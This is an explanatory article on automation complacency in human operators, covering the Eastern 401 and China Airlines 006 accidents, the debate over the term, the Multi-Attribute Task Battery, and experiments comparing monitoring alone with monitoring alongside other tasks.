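# Concurrent task load and complacency in monitoring automated systems

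## Monitoring automation and the meaning of complacency

Automation complacency occurs when the person responsible for an automated system, the operator, monitors it poorly and so notices a failure too late or not at all. The operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a driver or a software developer. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying complacency in aviation in the 1970s. It appears mainly when the operator has a concurrent task, meaning any other task to do while the automation needs watching. A 1993 experiment with simulated flight tasks showed that people doing several things at once often miss failures they easily catch when monitoring is their only task.

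### Two accidents

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 carrying 176 people, was approaching Miami when a green light that should have confirmed the position of the nose landing gear failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Over the next six minutes, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the first officer removed the light's lens assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The second officer climbed down into a bay below the flight deck to look at the gear. The captain divided his attention between helping the first officer and giving orders, and had not assigned anyone to watch the instruments.

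The original fault was a pair of burned-out bulbs. Nearly five minutes before the crash, the flight recorder registered a slight downward movement. The investigators thought the captain might have pushed against his control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two computers was in use, released the autopilot's altitude hold. From then on the autopilot held the aircraft's pitch but not its altitude. The only signs of the change were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' panels. One or both pilots later eased the throttles back, probably to correct the speed, and the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chord sounded when it was 250 feet off the selected altitude, but no one remarked on it. An air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along; the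 crew answered that they would like to turn back. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two more died later of their injuries.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its No. 4 engine, the outer one on the right wing, failed to accelerate with the others. It flamed out about a minute and a half later. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust. Because it could not control the rudder, it used the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, turning the control wheel further and further left, to almost 23 degrees. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel. He followed the engine problem and then the falling airspeed, until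 he was looking only at the airspeed indicator. The attitude indicator beside it showed the aircraft banking right, past 20 degrees and then past 45. When he switched the autopilot off, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine first failed to accelerate, he could not make sense of what the aircraft was doing. It rolled over and fell more than 31,000 feet before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

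The NTSB named distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot as causes, and concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Its investigators also considered fatigue. The upset came at 2:14 a.m. Taipei time, after about ten hours in the air, but they found the captain alert to the situation as it developed and did not list fatigue as a cause.

The autopilot did not break down in either accident. Flight 401's autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because someone had accidentally released that function, while Flight 006's kept correcting for a dead engine until it could correct no further. For monitoring purposes, both still count as automation failures, which are occasions when the automation does not do its job and the operator has to notice and act. The release of the altitude hold was also nearly a silent failure, one that no alarm or message announces.

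It is harder to tell from an accident how much the other work contributed, because the flight cannot be repeated with a working bulb. Other conditions may also have contributed. The night was moonless, the ground below was swamp, and Eastern's pilots had little experience with the autopilot mode in question because the airline did not permit them to fly in it. To isolate the effect of concurrent tasks, researchers need to compare people who only monitor with people who monitor while doing other tasks, keeping everything else the same.

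### Monitoring, reliability, trust and workload

An operator who monitors an automated system compares what it is doing with what it should be doing, and steps in when the two differ. Operators usually sample a display, looking at it from time to time and turning to other things in between. The reliability of the automation is the share of events it handles correctly, and the detection rate is the share of its failures that the operator notices in the time allowed.

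The detection rate matters even when reliability is high. Suppose that an operator checks a fraction *s* of all events, chosen at random, and catches every failure among them. If the automation has reliability *r*, the operator misses *N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) failures on average in *N* events. An operator who checks nine in ten events on a 90% reliable system therefore misses an average of one failure per hundred events, the same as an operator who checks nothing on a 99% reliable system. A decline in monitoring can thus cancel out an improvement in reliability. As early as 1973, the NTSB observed that flight crews relied more on automatic equipment as it became more reliable, and monitored the instruments less when something more pressing came up.

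Trust is the expectation that the automation will do its job. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation instead of doing or checking it. People tend to rely on what they trust, but an operator who is too busy to check a system may rely on it despite distrusting it. Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited mental capacity. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration.

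Monitoring can also get worse when the operator has no other task. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. This decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement. It complicates any study of complacency, because an operator who misses a failure late in a long session may have been busy with another task or may have been watching for too long.

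Some pairs of tasks interfere with each other far more than others. A driver can steer while following spoken directions, but can hardly steer while reading a map. Multiple resource theory, which the American psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from about 1980, explains this by dividing mental capacity into partly separate pools. Seeing and hearing use different pools, as do spatial and verbal material, and manual and spoken responses. Perceiving and thinking together use a different pool from carrying out a response. Two tasks that need the same sense or the same kind of response therefore interfere more than two equally hard tasks that do not. In a later version of the theory, Wickens calculated the predicted interference as the total demand of the two tasks plus a penalty for each pool they share. Monitoring a display is mostly visual, so by this reasoning a second visual task should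 harm it most, especially because the eyes can point at only one place at a time. Warning sounds do not compete for the eyes, but other tasks can still interfere with them. When the altitude chord sounded on Flight 401, the crew were deep in talk about a lens assembly, which already occupied their listening, thinking and speaking.

### A working definition of complacency

Early definitions described complacency as a state of mind. A 1970s NASA scheme for coding pilots' incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction that could lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all was well. Such a state is hard to observe, and after an accident investigators can only infer it from the failure they want to explain.

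Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and settled on a definition in terms of behaviour. It has three parts:

- an operator is monitoring an automated system;
- the operator monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires;
- the poor monitoring has a directly observable effect on the performance of the system, usually a missed failure or a very late response.

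The definition no longer includes self-satisfaction. An operator who misses a failure counts as complacent whether he assumed that all was well or worried about the automation but could not get round to looking at it. Someone must also show that he looked too seldom, because bad luck or poor eyesight can also cause a miss. A person may look straight at a display and still fail to take in what it shows.

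Whether monitoring counts as complacent therefore depends on the standard used to judge it. The standard was clear for Flight 401, because good practice and company training both required one pilot to watch the progress of the flight at all times. Flight 006 is a more mixed case. The captain should have been watching the attitude indicator and did not. But the clearest sign of trouble was the deflected control wheel, which according to the NTSB lay outside his regular scanning pattern, so he could have followed that pattern perfectly and still missed it. Laboratory researchers also have to decide how often a system should be checked, and some doubt that infrequent checks are a fault when the system rarely fails.

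A related term is automation bias, which concerns automated aids that give warnings or advice. People show it when they rely on the aid's output instead of gathering and weighing the information themselves, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display wrongly reports a fire. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when a pilot overlooks a real fire because the display stayed blank. Omission errors closely resemble complacency, since in both cases the operator takes the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

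Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. If attention is the common factor, it is a mistake to blame missed failures mainly on the operator's character.

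### The dispute over the word

Some researchers would rather drop the term. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their leading example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They objected that it replaces one large label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. They also held that no observation could refute such a notion, and that people readily apply it to situations it was not devised for. The reasoning easily becomes circular. For example, an investigator might say that a crew missed a descent because they were complacent, then cite the missed descent as evidence of their complacency. The psychologist John Flach had warned in the 1990s of the same circularity with situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on.

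Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts, and pointed to a large body of experiments on each. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can keep these measurements separate from the performance they are meant to predict.

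The reply answers the charge of circularity, at least where researchers make the separate measurement. Under the behavioural definition, a claim of complacency can be false. If operators who miss failures look at the automation as often as those who catch them, infrequent checking does not explain the misses. After most accidents, however, nobody has a record of where the crew were looking, so circularity is hard to avoid. The critics are also right that a measured shortfall in looking still needs explaining. Calling Flight 401's crew complacent adds little to saying that they did not watch the altimeter. A jammed lens, an autopilot function that switched off almost unnoticed and a captain who had assigned nobody to the instruments explain much more.

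Critics of the vocabulary also object on moral grounds that it has moved from journals into inquests and courtrooms, where practitioners are now accused of having "lost" situation awareness. They propose studying how people, instruments and procedures together make sense of a situation. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasted this approach with one that measures an individual's cognition against a norm. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extended the criticism to the habit of treating people as components of a work system, which they traced back to the mechanical philosophy of the eighteenth century. This is a fair criticism of experiments that put one person in front of one screen, since they leave out the colleague who might have noticed a failure. It does not refute the finding that the same person, at the same screen, detects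 fewer failures when there is other work to do.

Other work may affect monitoring in several ways. It may take the operator's eyes off the display, or use up the capacity needed to understand what the operator sees there. Under pressure of work, the operator may also choose, perhaps sensibly, to hand more over to the automation and stop checking it. When demand is so low that attention to the task suffers, a condition called underload, some additional work might even help. These differences matter in practice because a louder alarm may help an operator who is looking elsewhere, but it does nothing for one who has too little to do and faces a failure that sets off no alarm.

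## The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) is a computer program that gives one person several simplified flight tasks to do at the same time. Most laboratory experiments on complacency have used it or a program derived from it. J. Raymond Comstock of NASA's Langley Research Center and Ruth Arnegard of Old Dominion University developed it around 1990 to study workload. They wanted tasks that resembled a flight crew's work but that non-pilots could also do. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes the program in full and includes its code.

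The experimenter writes a script that schedules each event to the second. Every participant can therefore face the same faults at the same times, whatever other tasks they have to do.

### The tasks on the screen

The tracking task occupies the top middle of the screen. A small circle representing the aircraft keeps drifting from the centre of its window, and the operator brings it back with a joystick. The program generates the drift by adding several sine waves, so the path looks random but is the same for everyone. The task needs almost constant attention because the circle starts drifting again as soon as the operator lets go.

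Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America in Washington adapted the battery for research on automation, first calibrating its tracking task. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 12 volunteers at three speeds of drift and found that tracking error rose with speed. The group used the middle speed in its later experiments. At that speed, the fastest sine wave takes about 16 seconds per cycle.

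Four vertical gauges to the left of the tracking window show the temperature and pressure of two engines. Their pointers move constantly but normally stay within one unit of the middle of the scale. When a gauge develops a fault, its pointer moves around a higher or lower point instead. Above the gauges are a green light that is normally on and a red one that is normally off. In NASA's original version, the operator also had to press a key whenever either light changed.

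The fuel task fills the lower right of the screen with a diagram of six tanks and eight pumps. The operator has to keep each of the two main tanks at 2,500 units while it loses 800 units a minute, so a tank that gets no fuel runs dry in just over three minutes. One pump brings 600 units a minute from a supply that never runs out, but with only this pump on, the main tank still loses 200 units a minute. Another pump brings 800 units a minute from a smaller tank, and with both pumps on, the main tank gains 600. The operator can balance the main tank by running the second pump about a quarter of the time, but must also keep the smaller tank from emptying. Pumps sometimes fail for a while and show red. A repaired pump comes back switched off even if it was running before, so the operator must remember to turn it on again.

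In the radio task, a recorded voice in the operator's headphones reads out a call sign twice and then an instruction to change the frequency of one of four radios. The operator follows instructions for "NGT504" and ignores those for other aircraft. The full battery has a window that shows when tracking and radio work will be due over the next eight minutes. Experimenters can freeze the screen at any point and bring up the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The early complacency experiments left out the radio task and used only tracking, fuel and gauges.

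### One gauge fault

Parasuraman's group started with a version of the battery that could automate only the tracking task. They added automation for the gauges and the fuel system, and a way to script automation failures so that experimenters could test whether operators missed them.

Suppose the script calls for a fault in the first engine's temperature. The pointer on the temperature gauge moves off centre and continues to fluctuate around its new position. If the automation is working, the red light comes on and the program corrects the fault in 4 seconds. The operator's response keys do nothing during this time.

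If the automation fails, the pointer shifts in the same way, but the red light stays off and the green light, labelled "OK", stays on. The operator has 10 seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press the key for that gauge. A correct press sends the pointer back to the middle, where it holds still for 1.5 seconds. If the operator does not respond, the program corrects the fault when the 10 seconds are up.

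This is a silent failure, and the green light makes it harder to catch because it suggests that all is well. An operator who watches only the lights will notice only the faults that need no action, so the operator has to check the gauges often. Brief glances every 20 seconds would fall within a 10-second fault only half the time. Glances every 10 seconds would catch every fault if the operator needed no time to react.

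The group also devised a test in which the automation never fails but sometimes works imperfectly. For example, it might take 10 seconds to correct a gauge instead of 4. The experimenter asks afterwards how many such lapses the operator noticed. This adds no work for the operator during the session, but it tests memory as well as monitoring.

### Scoring

A hit is a press of the right key before the time runs out, and a miss is a failure that passes without one. The detection rate covers only automation failures, so noticing a fault that the automation handled does not raise it. A false alarm is a press when no gauge has a fault. The program also records the rare presses of the wrong key during a real fault. In NASA's log, a hit appears with its response time (such as 3.68 seconds), a miss with a negative number, and a false alarm with a zero.

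Reaction time is the time from the start of a failure to the key press. Researchers average it over detected failures only, so it can be misleading on its own. An operator can miss most failures and still have a short average reaction time if they happen to be looking at the gauges when the others begin.

For tracking, the usual score is the root-mean-square (RMS) error. The program repeatedly measures how far the circle is from the centre and calculates

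RMS error = √[Σ(*x*² + (*Ky*)²) / *N*]

where *x* and *y* are the horizontal and vertical distances in pixels, *K* converts vertical pixels to horizontal ones, and *N* is the number of measurements. In one stretch of about 15 seconds from NASA's sample data, 150 measurements gave squares that add up to 51,279. Dividing by 150 and taking the square root gives an error of 18.5 pixels. Squaring makes large excursions count for more. An operator who is always 10 pixels off scores 10, but one who spends half the time on target and half 20 pixels away scores about 14. Researchers score the fuel task in a similar way, from the distance between each main tank and 2,500 units.

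These other scores matter for studying complacency. If people in one condition detect more failures but track worse, they may just have moved their attention from one window to another.

### What a ten-minute block can measure

The second part of *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each person completed twelve 10-minute blocks over four sessions. Every block contained 16 gauge faults, four on each gauge, half upwards and half downwards. At high reliability the automation handled 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) and left two to the operator. At low reliability it handled nine (56.25%) and left seven. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks.

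A block at high reliability contains two failures, so an operator can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. If an operator's true detection rate is *p*, the rate measured from *n* independent failures typically differs from *p* by the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives the standard error for an operator whose true detection rate is 50%.

| | 87.5% reliability | 56.25% reliability |
|---|---|---|
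| Faults in a block | 16 | 16 |
| Failures left to the operator | 2 | 7 |
| Standard error for one block | 35 percentage points | 19 percentage points |
| Failures over ten blocks | 20 | 70 |
| Standard error over ten blocks | 11 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

Averaging over people makes detection rates more precise. Half the participants had automation with constant reliability, and half of those had the high level, so an even split would put six people in that group. Their combined detection rate for one block would be based on 12 failures. Its standard error would be at least 14 points, and larger in practice because some people miss far more failures than others. Averaging over blocks also improves precision, but it hides any change over time, including a vigilance decrement. Chance could therefore easily explain a modest difference between two groups in one block, but is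 a much less plausible explanation for a large difference that lasts for many blocks.

### Later versions

The original program ran on the desktop computers of about 1990 and needed a second machine with a speech card for the radio messages. The U.S. Air Force released its own version, AF-MATB, in 2010. *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery (AF-MATB)* (Miller, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) documents an update in which researchers can hide any task, which lets them compare a single-task condition showing only the gauges with a multi-task condition that includes the other tasks. The gauges have an automated mode with scripted failures, and the fuel automation can fail too, for example by overfilling a tank while the pumps appear to be off. The program can also send a signal to other equipment at each event, so researchers can match a recording of brain activity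 or eye movements to the moment a pointer shifted.

NASA followed with MATB-II, and Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues (2011) described it in a user's guide, *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software*. The software ran on the Windows systems of the time and kept the experiment's settings and list of events in separate text files, so researchers could change the time limits, pump rates and sequence of faults without rewriting the program. They could also switch on a training mode with on-screen explanations.

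However, NASA did not make the MATB-II code freely available, and other laboratories kept building their own variants. One dropped the scheduling window and the display of pump rates. The variants made it hard to tell whether two studies had used the same test. OpenMATB, published in 2020, is meant to solve this problem with free source code and scripts that researchers can read and share. It stays close to the original by default, but users can add tasks, questionnaires or new kinds of automation.

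The battery is still widely used. By April 2018, Google Scholar listed 681 publications that mentioned it, more than half of them from 2010 or later. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, introduced a version that keeps the four classic kinds of task and is meant for studying workload, trust in automation, and automation that changes with the operator's needs. Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback*, added autopilot disruptions, a difficulty level that adapts during the session, and shocks as punishment, which give participants a stake in how they perform.

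### Limits as an instrument

Automation that fails twice in ten minutes would be intolerable in an aircraft. Experimenters accept such a rate because realistic rates would take too long to study. With 16 faults every ten minutes, automation that is 99% reliable would take about two hours to fail twice, and automation that is 99.9% reliable would take about 21 hours. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still do harm at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but their experiment could not test this. Frequent failures presumably also give people reminders to check the automation that operators of more reliable systems do not get.

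Many of the numerical settings are also arbitrary. A gauge fault lasted 20 seconds in NASA's sample settings of 1992, but 10 seconds in Parasuraman's experiments. Someone who glances at the gauges every 20 seconds might catch nearly every fault under the longer limit but only half under the shorter one. Detection rates from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless the laboratories used the same settings.

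A missed engine fault in the battery also disappears after ten seconds, without affecting the tracking or fuel tasks. On China Airlines Flight 006, by contrast, the effects of the failed engine showed on other instruments, which gave the crew several chances to notice. Participants in battery studies are usually students or other volunteers with no flying experience, and they work alone, in some studies after as little as ten minutes' practice. Researchers have tested pilots too.

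The instructions also make complacency harder to establish. In the 1992 experiment, participants practised giving equal attention to all three tasks. The experimenters then told them that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. The experimenters did not tell them how often to check the gauges. A low detection rate therefore shows that participants missed failures, but it is harder to show that they looked less often than they should have, which the behavioural definition of complacency requires.

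In their criteria for the task set, Parasuraman and colleagues said they wanted a balance between resemblance to real flight and experimental control, with a bias towards control in the early stages. This was a sensible choice for studying the effect of concurrent tasks. If two groups face the same faults with the same time limits, and only one also has to perform the tracking and fuel management tasks, the artificial settings cannot by themselves explain why that group misses more faults. The settings can still hide a difference, however, because MATB-II allows time limits of up to 60 seconds, and with a limit that long even a busy operator might catch every failure.

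## Monitoring alone and monitoring among other tasks

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would alert air traffic controllers to possible conflicts between aircraft. Its planners accepted that the aids would miss some conflicts and expected controllers to catch those. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether people could do this. Participants had only the monitoring task, and the aid did no lasting harm to their performance. Later experiments that added other tasks found much larger declines in monitoring performance.

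### A radar display with an imperfect aid

Forty university students with no air traffic control training sat for two hours at a console that resembled a controller's radar unit. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and text beside each one showed its identity, altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to spot. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which the students could detect only by comparing the numbers. They had 90 seconds to respond to either event.

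Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message when it detected two aircraft at the same altitude. The experimenters told them that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching these was an important part of their job. It missed two of the 24 pairs in the session, so it was about 92% reliable. The first miss came about halfway through the first half hour and the second in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other students saw the same aircraft but had to find every pair themselves.

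Students with the aid caught 35 of its 40 failures (87.5%), and students without it caught 36 of the same 40 pairs (90%). The aid slowed people down at first. They took 28.2 seconds on average to notice its first failure, while the unaided students took 14.1 seconds to find the same pair. By the second failure the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups said they became more bored and less attentive over the two hours, to about the same degree.

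Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students to depend more and more on the aid, which would widen the gap towards the end. They suggested that the students saw themselves as the computer's backup and took the role seriously. They warned that complacency might still develop in real control rooms, where failures would be much rarer than two in two hours.

Other features of the design probably helped as well. The time limit was nine times as long as the one for a gauge fault in Parasuraman's MATB experiments, so a slow response still counted as a detection. The aid did not cover the Xs, so students who had it still needed to read the blocks of text, which also showed the altitudes. An operator has less reason to look at a display when automation covers everything on it.

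All nine misses occurred in the last half hour, which is less reassuring about monitoring as an only task. Each student faced one of these pairs in that period, and 15 of the 20 students with the aid caught it, compared with 16 of the 20 without it. The unaided students' average time to find a pair also rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. This vigilance decrement affected only the difficult comparison of altitudes. The time to spot the Xs did not change significantly, and nobody missed any.

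### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested monitoring with and without other tasks in two experiments with 40 people in total. Both used the MATB's gauges as the automated task. Participants in one experiment also performed the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, while those in the other only watched the gauges. The multi-task experiment had the same design as a 24-person experiment in the group's 1992 report. If it also had 24 participants, the single-task experiment had 16.

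The group took its main idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens if the device behaves the same way each time. She called this premature cognitive commitment. The researchers reasoned that people would be more likely to form such an attitude to automation with constant reliability, and would stay more open-minded about automation whose reliability varied.

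They therefore compared constant and variable reliability. In the constant condition, reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% throughout. In the variable condition, it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants in both conditions faced an average of 4.5 failures per block, so only the pattern of failures differed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower level as 52%, which is probably an error. Each block had 16 faults, so reliability would be 50% if the automation handled eight and 56.25% if it handled nine.

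In the multi-task experiment, people using automation with variable reliability detected 82% of its failures, while those using automation with constant reliability detected 33%. The two groups performed about equally at first and diverged after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that the variable-reliability group then passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low throughout.

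The researchers could rule out several simpler explanations for the variable-reliability group's better monitoring. Both groups had detected faults well in manual practice, so one was not just better at the task. They responded equally fast, so the variable-reliability group had not gained accuracy by taking more time. Both groups also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so it had not neglected its other work to monitor better.

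More surprisingly, people missed failures of constant-reliability automation at similar rates whether it failed twice or seven times in a block, and the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that the variable-reliability group did better only because failures were more frequent in some of its blocks. But with only about six people at each constant level, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

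When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last two blocks, participants had to deal with all 32 faults themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still performed worse than the variable-reliability group. Every fault now needed a response, so the rarity of failures cannot explain the remaining gap. The constant-reliability group had apparently learned a way of dividing their attention that they did not fully give up when conditions changed.

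A higher detection rate alone does not make variable reliability a good design. The share of all faults that the automation or the operator handles is *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*, where *r* is the reliability and *d* is the operator's detection rate. The table applies this formula to the results, assuming people detected failures equally well at both reliability levels.

| Automation | Average reliability | Operator's detection rate | Faults handled by either |
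|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low | 56% | 33% | 71% |
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Variable | 72% | 82% | 95% |

The operator with variable automation is thus only three points ahead of one with constant high reliability, and faces more than twice as many failures. The finding is more useful as evidence about attention, because it shows that people with the same number of manual tasks and the same average failure rate can monitor well or badly depending on what they have come to expect from the automation.

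In the single-task experiment, detection was nearly perfect, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Constant reliability, which led to many misses in the multi-task experiment, did little or no harm when monitoring was the only task.

### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in each 30-minute session, so participants did not get the reminders that frequent failures give. Some of the 36 participants watched the gauges while also doing a tracking task and managing fuel, some watched only the gauges, and some did a much simpler visual monitoring task on its own. The researchers compared detection in the automated sessions with detection in manual practice.

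| Task | Manual practice | Automated session | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges with tracking and fuel | 83% | 58% | 25 |
| Gauges alone | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| Simple visual task alone | 83% | 42% | 41 |

The first two rows agree with the 1993 result, though the difference between them is smaller than it was in that study. People who also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel missed about four in ten automation failures, while people who only watched the gauges missed about one in eight. The third row does not fit the idea that concurrent tasks cause people to miss failures, because the people with the simplest task and nothing else to do missed the most.

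These percentages come from few observations. If participants were split evenly, each condition had 12 people, and 12 people with one failure each cannot produce a detection rate of 88%. Detecting 21 of 24 failures would give that rate, which suggests that each person completed two sessions. If so, the multi-task group caught 14 of 24 failures and the simple-task group caught 10.

The two gauge conditions differ by about 29 points. The standard error of that difference is about 12 points if a person's two sessions are independent, and about 17 if each person either catches both failures or misses both. The difference is therefore 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The 17-point difference between the multi-task group and the simple-task group is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The experiment gives good reason to think that both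 dull and busy tasks can be bad for monitoring, but not that dull tasks are worse.

The manual baseline was also much shorter than the automated session (a 5-minute practice block versus 30 minutes), so some of the decline could come from time on watch rather than automation. A better baseline would have been 30 minutes of manual monitoring with equally rare faults.

In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), 13 people performed the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks by hand for 30 minutes. They detected 73% of the gauge faults on average and improved from one ten-minute block to the next. So half an hour of work on several tasks does not necessarily make people worse at noticing faults. But these participants had 16 faults to detect in every block, far more than someone waiting for a single failure.

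No such control exists for the simple visual task. People may have missed its failures because the task was automated, or because they spent half an hour watching an undemanding display on which almost nothing happened.

### Other levels of reliability

The 1992 report found no difference between constant reliabilities of 56.25% and 87.5%, but other researchers have found that people monitor automation less well as it becomes more reliable. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the monitoring task by hand. This suggests that automation lowers detection even when it fails often enough to give people good reason to check it.

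Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, came much closer to the reliability of real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays for failures, with reliabilities of 87%, 98% and 99.7%. At 99.7%, automation fails about once in 333 events, compared with once in eight at the higher level used in 1993. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

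Monitoring got worse as the automation became more reliable, and the most reliable automation impaired it severely. It also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse on displays that took more thought to interpret. Bailey (2004) had reported the same pattern in his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, and found that performance on the demanding displays kept declining with experience.

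These results support the earlier suspicion that automation with reliability above 98% can still induce complacency. They do not show that concurrent tasks caused the complacency, because every participant had to fly the aircraft and no group only monitored. The effect of experience also has two possible explanations. A person who has used a system for five hours has had more time to learn that it rarely fails, but has also spent more time monitoring it.

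Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found more complacency in monitoring when the automation's reliability was constantly high. They tested 120 non-pilots on a multi-task flight simulation, three times as many people as in the two 1993 experiments combined.

The replication by Linda Onnasch, Stefan Ruff and Dietrich Manzey in Berlin is the most informative for comparing conditions. They divided 65 engineering students equally among a manual group and four groups whose automation differed in reliability. They used the same gauges as the American group, with the same 10-second limit and 16 faults per block. Unlike in 1992, the experimenters told participants to give all three tasks equal priority.

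The automation also did less. It turned on a red light when it detected a fault, but the participant still had to find the faulty gauge and press the key. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, reports how many of the unannounced faults participants caught. The table also gives the number of such faults, calculated from the design.

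| Reliability of the alarm | Unannounced faults in the whole group | Detected by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 75% |
| 75% | 156 | 71% |
| 87.5% | 78 | 58% |
| 93.75% | 39 | 51% |

The detection rate fell steadily as reliability rose, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each person in the most reliable condition had only three alarm failures to catch during the experiment, so individual scores varied widely. The trend matches the findings of May and colleagues and of Bailey and Scerbo, which makes it more persuasive.

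When the automation was 87.5% reliable, people detected 58% of the failures, compared with 33% in the constant-reliability condition of the 1993 study. There are several possible reasons, which the experiment cannot separate. The equal-priority instructions may have encouraged people to check the gauges. Correcting every fault by hand also drew them to the gauges many times in each block. Finally, they worked for only half an hour in all, whereas the earlier participants had four half-hour sessions.

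Onnasch and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge the person and the automation together. By that measure, all the groups with an alarm did better than the manual group, handling between 91% and 96% of all faults compared with 73%. Someone who misses half of an alarm's failures may still be safer with the alarm than without it if the alarm fails seldom enough, though this does not help in the rare case where one missed failure is fatal.

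### Are failures missed only under multi-task load?

People can miss automation failures even when they have nothing else to do, although the 1993 experiments might seem to suggest otherwise. In the 1996 experiment, people with a single simple task missed more than half of the failures. With the gauges alone, they missed about one in eight. In the radar experiment, a quarter of the students who had the aid missed its late failure.

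A defender could reply that these misses have little to do with automation. Students without the radar aid missed almost as many late pairs, so tiredness or boredom is enough to explain those misses. Either may also explain the misses in the simple visual task, since there is no half-hour manual baseline to compare them with. The narrower claim would then be that automation makes monitoring worse only when there are concurrent tasks. The evidence so far neither refutes nor establishes this. Detection of the gauge faults was close to 100% in the 1993 single-task experiment, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. It might have appeared with rarer failures, a shorter time limit or a longer session.

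Concurrent tasks also make people worse at monitoring when no automation is involved, which further complicates the comparison. In the 1996 study's manual practice, people detected 100% of faults with the gauges alone and 83% with the tracking and fuel tasks added. In the automated sessions, the figures were 88% and 58%. Detection was thus 17 points lower with the added tasks under manual control and 30 points lower under automation, so more than half of the drop under automation was also present without it. The remaining 13 points could easily be due to chance in groups of 12.

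The other experiment in the 1992 report supports the same conclusion. Parasuraman and colleagues had 12 people monitor the gauges by hand while a computer took over either tracking or fuel management for ten minutes at a time. They noticed gauge faults faster when they had one task fewer. They were also somewhat more accurate, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit of automating tracking faded with practice.

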